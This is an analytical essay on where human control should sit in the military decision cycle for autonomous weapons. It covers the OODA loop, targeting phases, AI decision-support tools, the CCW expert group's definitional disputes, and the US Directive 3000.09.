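# Where human control must sit in the military decision cycle for autonomous weapons

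## What is the military decision cycle, and where do machines enter it?

The military decision cycle is the repeated sequence by which armed forces gather information about a situation, work out what it means, choose what to do and do it. Machines now do some of the work at every step, from merging signals from many sensors to steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about which steps people must control when the outcome is a use of force.

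The dispute involves two kinds of machine. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. United Nations texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and states have debated these systems in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations, such as a ranked list of proposed targets, but applies no force itself.

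### Boyd's loop

The best-known model of the military decision cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual from 1996, describes the four stages. People first observe, taking in information about themselves, their surroundings and the enemy. They then orient, using estimates, assumptions and judgements to turn that information into a mental picture. They decide what to do based on that picture, either by reflex or by working out a plan, and then they act, supervise the action and watch its results. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. In any organisation with more than one decision-maker, many such loops run at once and at different speeds.

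In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his briefings, Boyd (2018) started from dogfights and a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it. He generalised that to win, one should work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's decision loop. He argued that speed helps because opponents can no longer form a mental picture that fits what is happening to them, so they lose their orientation and then become confused.

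In a companion briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), Boyd called orientation "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He thought it grew out of a person's genetic heritage, cultural tradition, earlier experience and present circumstances, so it takes longer to build than a data feed. His slides borrow an example from the historian Martin van Creveld. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish listened to the radio networks of the units under him, and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. Boyd opened the same briefing by complaining that institutions respond to failures of command, such as the evacuation of Saigon, by asking for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. Yet people now cite his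 model in favour of building such a system.

Even the word "control" troubled Boyd. It ordinarily means to regulate and restrain, and he thought commanders who did too much of this stifled the people below them. In the end he proposed replacing "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership". Those who argue for human control over weapons want to bring back the restraining sense and apply it to machines.

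The armed forces mostly took from Boyd an emphasis on speed. According to Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the American services adopted his four-step model just to describe command and control, and only the Marine Corps accepted much more of the theory. Yet even the Marine Corps wrote in its manual that the lesson of the loop is tempo. The side that cycles faster gains a small advantage each time, until the slower side's actions no longer fit the situation. The manual adds that only relative speed counts and that patience has its place. General Charles Krulak, a former head of the Marine Corps, credited Boyd with lessons about "compressing time, using time as an ally" (quoted in Price 2023, *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*). Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the idea through the US Army's AirLand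 Battle doctrine of 1982 and into the network-centric warfare of the 1990s, whose planners joined sensors to precision weapons to shorten the cycle. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* adds that the loop has become established in the doctrine of many NATO countries.

Part of the reason for the focus on speed is surely practical. A staff can time a decision and a ministry can buy faster computers, but no procurement budget covers good orientation. Boyd's followers have objected to this focus. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website that hosts his briefings, describes a hypothetical case in which side A can read side B's orientation but B cannot read A's. A then sets the pace and holds the initiative, even though B's loops are inherently faster.

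The loop has a more basic defect as a model of command. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, adopt the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's criticism that it leaves out the commander's concept, planning, the delays in any real system, and exit criteria for deciding when to stop. Without these, speed is nearly all that remains to improve. Brehmer's own version, the "dynamic" OODA loop, makes the missing functions explicit. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the model works well outside the one-on-one air combat for which Boyd devised it. A large force contains many interdependent loops, and if one starts from a bad observation, haste spreads the error. He also points out that deciding quickly can be worse than waiting for the right moment.

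This criticism matters for human control because anyone who sees the loop purely as a race will see each human pause as a delay to remove. But Simpson and colleagues argue that good command includes knowing when battle is a proportionate response, and a commander needs time to judge that.

### The targeting cycle and the machines in it

Armed forces plan strikes with a targeting cycle rather than Boyd's diagram. The cycle is an official procedure whose steps vary from one country's doctrine to another's. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published versions into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staffs then identify and list targets and pick the means of attack. In the third phase, units execute the mission,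 which involves finding the particular person or object and striking it. Finally, analysts assess the effect. In practice the phases overlap, and information flows in both directions. Units use force only in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

Each of these phases contains its own loop, so Boyd's stages do not match the phases one to one. The staff who compile a target list observe, orient and decide over days or weeks, while a crew over the target goes through the same stages in minutes or seconds. The table shows where the main machine functions mostly fall.

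| Machine function | What the machine does | OODA stage | Targeting phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Merges radar, imagery and intercepted signals into one picture | Observe, orient | Target identification; execution |
| Target nomination | Proposes or ranks people and objects to attack | Orient, shading into decide | Target identification |
| Choice of weapon | Matches a munition to a target | Decide | Target identification |
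| Final guidance | Steers the weapon onto the target | Act | Execution |
| Damage assessment | Compares the site before and after | Observe again | Assessment |

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, sorts American decision-support tools along the same lines. The TITAN ground system gathers and displays battlefield data, which supports observing and orienting. In his view, Project Maven and Thunderforge also reach into the decide stage, because they use language models to suggest courses of action. The Pentagon unit that leads Thunderforge wants it to draft operations plans and test alternatives in automated wargames. In 1996 the Marine Corps held that, within orientation, machines process data and expert systems help a little with interpreting it, but judgement is "a purely human skill". A program that drafts the plan and tests the alternatives is, at least in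 form, doing work the Marine Corps reserved for people, however good or bad its judgement is. Raska worries that models trained on past data will make orientation faster but less reliable, and that commanders will see events only as several AI systems have already interpreted them.

Target nomination is the hardest function to place in the cycle. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person as a possible target because data on that person's daily movements and habits resemble the data on known suspects. This is formally analysis, and an officer still decides, but the system shapes that decision by determining which people come to the officer's attention. Machines are also beginning to influence the choice of weapon, though to a lesser extent. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help users choose a munition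 for a given target.

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in each phase of the cycle. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they identify, select and engage targets. Decision-support systems appear throughout the cycle, although their use in setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration. In the execution phase, for example, Israel's reported "Where's Daddy?" system uses mobile-phone location to alert operators when a person already on the target list reaches a given place.

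Errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, so the safeguards are limits that people set beforehand (on target types, area and duration) or a way for an operator to override the weapon in flight. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake displays a false entry on a screen, which leads to harm if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for these systems therefore depend on whether users can in practice challenge the software's output.

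In manual mode, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, detects and selects an incoming object, and the operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the selected object by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon or as decision support can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and its crew's orders. A rule that listed equipment by name would therefore not work for the Patriot, whose batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

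Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, observe that a machine can have a different degree of autonomy at each stage of the loop. In their examples, a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but people choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but does not move or fire on its own. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, and some analysts classify landmines as autonomous weapons.

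Three labels describe a person's role at the moment of engagement. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike, as when a Patriot crew works in manual mode. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes on its own while a person watches and can stop it, as when a Patriot crew supervises auto-fire. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part after activation. These labels refer only to the last and shortest loop, the one over the target. They do not cover who built the target list, which is one reason some writers would drop the term "the loop" from the debate. The labels also do not measure how much thought a person gives to a strike. American diplomats told the CCW's expert group that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any.

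International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever equipment they use. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

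### One strike against a radar

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, is the classic example. Suppose an air force with such a weapon wants to fly through a valley that an enemy air-defence battery covers.

A commander decides that the battery must be out of action by a certain night. People make that choice today, though wargaming software may influence it. Aircraft and satellites then pick up radar pulses in the valley, and a program merges the bearings and proposes three likely sites. Either an analyst checks the sites and adds them to the target list, or the program adds them itself. The radar moves often and stays silent for long stretches, so a planner, or software that matches munitions to targets, chooses the loitering munition over a missile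 aimed at fixed coordinates.

Someone now has to give the munition a target profile, the general description that it will match against what its sensors detect. Here the profile is a frequency band and a pattern of pulses. A search area and a maximum flight time limit where and for how long the munition may search. An officer might enter all of these by hand or accept values that a program suggests. The commander, with legal advice, weighs the risk to civilians in the search area against the value of silencing the radar, and orders the launch.

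Over the valley, the munition runs its own loop within seconds. Its receiver picks up a pulse, its processor compares the pulse with the profile, and if two radars are transmitting, its program picks one. The three labels refer to the point between that match and the dive. Depending on its design, the munition waits for an operator's approval, signals that it is about to dive and does so unless the operator aborts, or dives without operator input. If the enemy switches the radar off during the dive, the operator or the program must either break off the attack or continue to the radar's last known position. If no radar ever transmits, the munition lands or destroys itself, as people decided before launch. After an attack, a drone photographs the site, software compares the new images with the old, and an analyst (or the software) marks the radar as destroyed or returns it to the list.

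A military radar is a relatively easy target to identify because it has a distinctive signature and civilians carry nothing like it. But the munition's receiver can establish only that an emitter resembles the target profile. That helps considerably with distinction, but the receiver cannot detect a family sheltering beside the antenna. Proportionality therefore depends on what people knew about the search area when they launched the munition, or on a second sensor and someone to interpret its data. Longer flights and larger search areas require the launch judgement to cover more, and longer flights also give the facts behind it more time to change.

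### Scope and timing

Arguments about a strike like this one often confuse two separate questions. The first is scope, or which functions a rule covers. A rule might apply only to the munition's matching and diving, or also to the software that proposed the three sites. The second is timing, or when a person must exercise control. A rule might accept the commander's judgement at launch, or require somebody to confirm the target once the pulse comes in. A government could cover the listing software and still accept a judgement at launch, or exclude it and require confirmation before the dive.

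Three positions recur in the debate. The strike-only position is that special limits should cover only the functions that select and strike targets. The stage-neutral position is that people must control the use of force, but not necessarily at any particular stage of the cycle. The whole-cycle position is that people must take a real part in every stage, including the sensing and analysis that produce targets.

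Strike-only is a view about scope and stage-neutral is a view about timing, so one government can hold both, and the three views do not form a single scale from lax to strict. The United States held both in the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, its defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without human intervention, which is a strike-only scope. It did not specify a stage for human control. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Firlej and Taeihagh show that most of its detail concerned design, testing and training, well before any battle. It required a weapon to break off or seek fresh human input only if the weapon could not complete an engagement as its operator intended.

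Only the whole-cycle position answers both questions, and it conflicts with each of the other positions. In the valley case, the rule would cover the software that proposed the three sites, and a commander's care at launch would not make up for an analyst who had merely passed along the software's list.

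## Should limits cover only the functions that select and strike targets?

For most of the past decade, diplomats in Geneva have proceeded as if limits should cover only the functions that select and strike targets. As SIPRI notes, the CCW debate has concentrated on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and the expert group's draft text would not cover AI software that merely informs a targeting decision. Governments have good reasons to keep the scope this narrow. But even those who want a rule only on these functions have had great trouble agreeing on where selecting begins.

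### The case for a narrow rule

Many people think firing a weapon carries a moral weight that earlier steps in the cycle, such as merging radar tracks, do not, because firing may kill someone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has long pressed this point. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See takes a similar position. In August 2026 its delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV to the expert group as saying that moral judgement is more than calculation because it "involves conscience, personal responsibility, and the recognition of the other as a person". The remark appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session.

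Modern weapons automate many functions, including navigation, flight control and communications, and most of this automation is uncontroversial. In 2014 the ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" for the automated tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, traces the term's history in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

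American officials favor much the same scope for more practical reasons. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said the most important issue is whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets for them. A definition based on that function applies equally to a simple circuit and a neural network, so it does not go out of date as the technology improves, whereas one based on "levels" of autonomy might.

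A narrow rule is also easier to agree on. The expert group adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so one government can hold up a text. The existing scope already worries some governments. India, for example, told the group in August 2026 that the "technological components" in the draft have more peaceful uses than military ones, and asked for a paragraph to protect civilian research. A clause covering all military analysis software would presumably face much stronger resistance.

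It is less clear whether a narrow rule is easier to check. Inspectors could at least test a munition, while an army can rewrite its targeting software overnight. But in an example from the United States (2020), a missile's classification depends on how it is used. American policy classes a missile that can recognise and strike tanks as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself. Taking the missile apart would not show an inspector which use the crew intended. Compliance depends on the firing orders, which armies do not readily show to outsiders.

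Finally, automation earlier in the cycle can protect people. A planner can learn more about who lives on a street from a week of drone footage sorted by software than from one photograph. Software that gets ammunition or blood supplies to the right place spares soldiers from driving extra convoys under fire. A rule that made such tools harder to field could leave soldiers and civilians worse off.

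Supporters of this scope disagree sharply about how strict the limits should be. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes "select and engage" as the predominant definition and argues that the principle of distinction limits how armies may use such weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The United States wants few new obligations. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), its delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The ICRC uses nearly the same definition but wants hard prohibitions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships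 and military radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

The narrow scope also suits a country that is automating every step before the decision to fire. Breaking Defense (2023) described a Pentagon plan for a network that would combine sensor data from every domain, identify key targets and choose the best weapon from any of the services, while people decided whether to fire. The State Department treated the Geneva talks as covering "the narrower issue of autonomous weapons" and set out its views on military AI in general in a separate political declaration.

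### What identifying, selecting and engaging involve

When the loitering munition in the valley example matches a radar pulse to its target profile, most delegations now call this identifying. Settling on one of two radars is selecting, and the dive is engaging. Sari found no real dispute in the expert group about engaging, which means applying force to a target. Nearly all the disagreement has been about identifying and selecting.

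He counts at least five senses of "identify" in the group's records. It can mean only that a sensor has detected something. It can mean confirming that the thing detected is the one target a person assigned to the weapon. The main sense is matching sensor data to a target profile. Delegates have also used the word for drawing up that profile, which people do before launch, and for the judgement that a person or object is a lawful target.

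If a treaty counts a weapon as autonomous only when it can identify targets without human help, its scope depends on what "identify" means. If the word means detecting, almost any weapon with a sensor qualifies. If it means matching a target to a profile, a munition that searches a valley for signals in a set frequency band qualifies, but a pressure mine does not. If it also includes drawing up the profile, the munition no longer qualifies, because an officer entered the frequency band. That reading would also exclude practically every other weapon now in service, which could leave the treaty with little to regulate.

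The meaning of "select" is not much more settled. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, finds targets using parameters its controller has set but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. Sari cites Phalanx as the best-known automated weapon in service.

His own account of selection starts from NATO doctrine, in which choosing a target is a long process of elimination. The alliance's political council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staffs list particular candidates, check the intelligence behind them, and assess whether each is a lawful military objective. Those that pass go on a second list, while those that need special care or that nobody may attack go on other lists. Commanders then rank the remaining targets and approve some for attack. The crew must still positively identify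 the target before firing. When a target appears unexpectedly, people apply the same criteria quickly.

A weapon could in principle take over all of this. Sari thinks that is unrealistic for now, since a deployed munition lacks the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. He is not convinced even by the most-cited candidate, the Turkish Kargu-2 munitions that a UN panel reported in Libya in 2020. The panel credited them with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but its account does not establish that they developed and validated targets on board. At the opposite extreme, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target. The interesting weapons, such as the Harpy, fall between these extremes. People choose the area it searches and the kind of emitter it looks for, and the Harpy finds the particular radar itself.

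Even in a truly autonomous weapon, people do some of the identifying and selecting of targets. Sari concludes that a definition of such weapons should be based on how operators and the machine divide the work. He would return to "select and engage", reading "select" broadly enough to include identification.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify its targets, and Sari also reads this duty as covering the actual object that the weapon will hit. An operator may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on camera is a launcher or a lorry. If the weapon finds its particular target only after launch, the operator cannot have finished verifying that target at launch. The ICRC, however, suggests that the operator must fully meet this duty before activating the weapon. If both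 are right, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully send a weapon to find its own targets.

It also matters whether a definition joins its verbs with "and" or "or". If a weapon must identify, select *and* engage targets by itself, then it falls outside the definition when a person does any one of these, and a person who approves each target without scrutiny might be enough to exclude it. With *or*, far more systems count, including guided missiles that armies have used lawfully for decades. Both sides have appealed to precedent. At a session in early 2025, delegations that favoured "and" cited the group's agreed conclusions of 2019, but Sari checked the passage and found that it uses "or".

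### How "identify" came and went

The Chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. The table gives the main changes to its opening paragraph, along with the 2019 conclusion that preceded it and the text the group finally adopted.

| Date | What the system does without a human | What else was notable |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | One function could be enough |
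| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage | Included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks" |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | The clause on support disappeared |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | The Chair took "select" to include identifying |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Human-set target parameters do not take a system out |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | Systems sent at a "specific target or group of targets" are out |
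| 4 September 2026 | Identify, select and engage | Adds "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The shorter formula of May 2025 lasted only a few months. At an online meeting on 28 May, Israel, South Korea and Singapore asked the Chair to restore "identify", and the United States reminded the group that it had already accepted identification as an essential characteristic in 2019. Varella (2025) describes the exchange in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a treaty. The American delegation argued that loitering munitions and ships' guns can generally identify a target, whereas a contact mine explodes when something touches it. Crude mines have existed for more than a century and have their own rules, so restoring the word would usefully exclude them. South Korea made much the same point.

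Austria replied that if the text included "identify", only one of the five loitering munitions in the Chair's background paper would count as an autonomous weapon. This appears to contradict the American claim that such munitions can generally identify their targets. Both statements could be true only if the two delegations meant different things by the word, with Austria presumably using a more demanding sense. This ambiguity makes Austria's objection to the drafting stronger than its count alone suggests, because a government could choose the demanding sense to keep a munition outside the treaty.

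The argument about mines seems weaker. On Sari's account, a mine does not select anything either, because it applies no discriminating criteria and does not choose between candidates. "Select and engage" would then exclude mines without the addition of "identify". The ICRC was not sure that excluding them was wise, and warned that the most archaic weapons, which anything in their surroundings can set off, are probably also the most indiscriminate. Article 36, a campaign group, feared that including "identify" would limit the discussion to complex futuristic systems. Australia was the most conciliatory. It thought a weapon might well identify targets, but it could accept the shorter formula because a separate machine might do the identifying.

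The ICRC mainly argued that one word should cover both identifying and selecting, because a weapon usually does both in one process. If the group insisted on two words, "identify" had to mean the weapon's search for something that fits the target profile, not the setting of the profile. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that, by the September 2025 session, some states were using "identification" for writing target profiles and others for recognising things that match them. The ICRC proposed defining the term roughly as scanning and matching. Several delegations liked the proposal, but France thought that an attempt to define "identify" could fail, as earlier attempts to define "lethality" had.

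In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the Chair restored the verb but left the definition out. Instead, he added that a system is not excluded from the characterisation just because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. This addresses the worst reading, under which the characterisation would cover only weapons that write their own target profiles. According to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), some observers still doubted that the added sentence was enough. Other delegations had the opposite concern, that it might cover ordinary homing missiles.

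To reassure those delegations, the Chair added an exclusion. In the June 2026 version, a system is not autonomous in the relevant sense if the people behind the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". But on 31 August, Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" is a group of targets, then the definition excludes a munition that searches the district for tanks, which is the kind of weapon that had worried states. The ICRC and Switzerland preferred "group of specific targets", which would require people to choose each object. The Chair had chosen "specific group of targets" because he thought the alternative made the mention of a group superfluous. China wanted to delete the other half of the compromise, the sentence about human-set parameters.

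Brazil also pointed out that a munition aimed at one specific vehicle might circle for hours or days before it attacks, and by then the vehicle may be parked outside a school. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Its example is awkward for any definition that relies on the three verbs, because the machine still determines when and where the explosion happens even though a person chose the target.

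### Where the weapon ends

Paragraph 25 of the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "integrated" or "functionally integrated". Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this change in wording may matter a great deal.

Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data help, but the battery can fire without them, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. It does, however, operate together with the battery. The Chair told delegations that the new phrase had the same meaning and merely avoided a term they understood differently, but Sari thinks that is open to question.

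A network that joins many sensors to many weapons is the more serious case. One drone may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm that it matches a profile, and the nearest launcher may fire. A minute later, three different machines may do these jobs. The network performs all the critical functions without a person, but no single machine performs them all, and nobody can state in advance which combination of machines is "the weapon". Sari notes that because paragraph 25 covers whatever is *capable* of the three functions, a literal reading might include individual sensors and processors that could contribute to a strike. States that are party to the First Additional Protocol might then have to put such equipment through the legal review required for any new weapon. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

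Russia insisted that the definition cover systems whose sensors, command elements and munitions are separate units. The United States wanted the wording to specify that the components' functions are integrated, so that the system as a whole identifies, selects and engages targets.

Both concerns are reasonable, but together they undermine the idea that a rule on striking can ignore everything before the strike. In the valley, a program proposed three likely radar sites. If an analyst checks the sites before passing them on, the program is decision support and falls outside the rule. If an engineer connects its output directly to the munition, which may take an afternoon, the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon. To apply the rule honestly, a government would need to know at all times how its software connects to its weapons, so it would have to closely monitor software that the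 rule supposedly leaves alone.

### Must an autonomous weapon be lethal?

The expert group's mandate has always concerned *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States have wanted to keep the word for that reason. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and many others would drop it. In Varella's summary, they argue that the law of war does not sort weapons by whether they kill, that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects.

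The Chair tried several compromises. In May 2025 he defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. He later removed the definition, and in the December text he kept the word but added that a system remains covered even if it can be used only to injure people or damage objects. When the argument resumed on 31 August 2026, the United States and India wanted the definition to include the words "with lethal force", Russia wanted "causing death to a person", and China asked for weapons designed to kill people. France answered that IHL does not define lethality. Switzerland warned that such additions would create new boundaries for lawyers to interpret, and that a test of what a weapon was designed for would shift attention from what it can do.

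The states that wanted lethality in the definition largely got it. Under paragraph 25, the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". How much the definition covers depends largely on how governments read "capable". On the wider reading, a weapon counts if it could kill. The Harpy would count even when it hits an empty vehicle, because its warhead can kill a radar crew, and so would most weapons with explosives. On the narrower reading, the definition excludes any engagement that kills nobody. This is roughly what Russia asked for when it told the group that strikes damaging only infrastructure went beyond the mandate.

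The narrower reading would be nearly useless to commanders as a rule. An officer who launches a munition at a radar does not know whether anyone will be standing next to it, and a legal duty has to apply before the explosion. The narrower reading would also exempt some serious harm, since a weapon that wrecks a water-pumping station may kill many people over the following month even if it kills nobody that day. Finally, it would defeat the ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to military objects and regulate them there. If strikes on objects did not count, the treaty would barely regulate the uses that the ICRC is willing to tolerate under conditions.

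Even the wider reading leaves out some weapons that target people. A turret that fires rubber bullets or an irritant at anyone who approaches a fence selects people and applies force to them, but its maker could argue that it cannot kill. The objection to machines choosing human targets applies to this turret too, whether or not the people it hits survive.

The mandate argument has some merit, because a group authorized to discuss lethal weapons should be cautious about extending its own remit. But that is a reason for one committee to stay within its terms of reference, and states could negotiate a future treaty under different ones. However, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that states could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

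### Who makes the targets?

A clear, workable rule for weapons that select and strike targets by themselves would cover a munition that dives on a radar in an empty valley, but not a program that searches a city's phone records and proposes several hundred people to kill, so long as someone approves each name and a crew drops the bombs. SIPRI cites Israel's reported use of AI decision-support systems in Gaza as an example of technology that some participants think raises the same concerns. For a few months in 2024, the draft included a clause on systems that "support" the three tasks, which might have covered such programs, but the Chair removed it.

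This is hard to reconcile with the moral argument for the strike-only position. If the concern is that no machine should decide who dies, then it matters where that decision is made, and it may be made when the target list is drawn up. The crew carrying out the strike often cannot know why a name is on the list. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark criticizes the phrase "fully autonomous" on related grounds, arguing that automating more functions of a weapon system, even if not all of them, may reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level. Sari finds that automated tools are already used at every stage of target selection, although none runs the whole process, and that in some cases they may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

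France gave the usual answer in August 2026. It said that a system falls outside this text if a person does the targeting, but that international law, above all IHL, still applies to it. This is correct as a statement of law. The duty to verify targets binds those who plan an attack, so a staff officer who plans a strike from a machine's list without checking it may already be breaking the law, and a gap in a weapons treaty would not make that lawful. Pakistan made the complementary point that paragraph 25 is only a description and does not itself prohibit or permit anything.

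But by the same reasoning, a treaty on autonomous weapons would be unnecessary too. IHL applies fully to those weapons, as the expert group's own drafts affirm, yet France and some forty other states still want a further instrument. If existing law is enough for the software that nominates targets but not for the weapon that finds them, there must be some relevant difference between the two.

The best reason to regulate the weapon more strictly than software that suggests targets is that a person must act on the software's output before it can hurt anyone. This justifies stricter rules for the weapon provided that the person has the time, information and inclination to reject a bad target. How often that is so depends on how people behave when they use such software, so a definition of "select" cannot settle it.

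## Can human control be exercised before the weapon is launched?

A gunner cannot call back a shell, but artillery is still considered to be under human control because the gunner decides where the shell will land and knows roughly what is there. Supporters of the stage-neutral position apply the same reasoning to weapons that find their own targets. They argue that people control a use of force if they can foresee and limit its effects. People may do this by testing the weapon, restricting where it searches, approving the strike or watching it happen, but supporters hold that none of these is necessary in every case.

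Launching a searching munition is only partly comparable to firing artillery. A shell lands on or near the place the gunner picked, whatever else has changed in the district, whereas a searching munition hits whatever fits the officer's chosen description in the chosen area when it arrives. Control before launch therefore depends on a forecast of what will fit that description, and the dispute is largely about how long such a forecast stays accurate.

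### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known official version of the position is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, reports in *NOTEWORTHY* that the directive received its first major update since 2012 in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the new text still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

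A person can exercise judgement over the use of force without judging each shot. An officer who sends a munition into a particular valley at a particular hour has exercised that judgement, even if no one sees the radar that the munition hits. American delegates have told the expert group that "appropriate" is deliberately not a single threshold. The Lieber Institute reports that they think the right amount of judgement varies with the system, the domain and the mission, and even between functions of one weapon.

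Many people have read more into the directive than it contains. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, responded, "He is simply wrong." A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners outside the Pentagon imagined a secret stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. The directive identifies which weapons need an extra round of senior review but, as Lawfare explains, neither bans nor permits any type of weapon. Even the Lieber Institute's article goes too far when it says that, in practice, operators must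 always be able to override the weapon. The directive's general rule concerns judgement and includes no blanket requirement for an override.

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* still places most of its controls well before any battle. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's critique of American policy, notes that a weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and that officials must check the training and doctrine before a new weapon enters service. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match its commander's intentions. The 2012 text mentioned only time. Adding geography makes the directive a fuller statement of the stage-neutral idea, because it turns the commander's intentions into limits the weapon must keep to after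 launch.

The word "appropriate" is the directive's weak point. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements but thought that some changes to definitions and terms made the directive worse. American officials can reply that armies manage to apply the many elastic words in the law of war, such as "feasible", though states have given that word some content through decades of practice that others can observe and criticise. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore cannot learn what reviewers have considered appropriate, and allies that adopt the wording do not thereby adopt the American interpretation of it. NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate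 levels of judgment and care", and British policy for "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets out.

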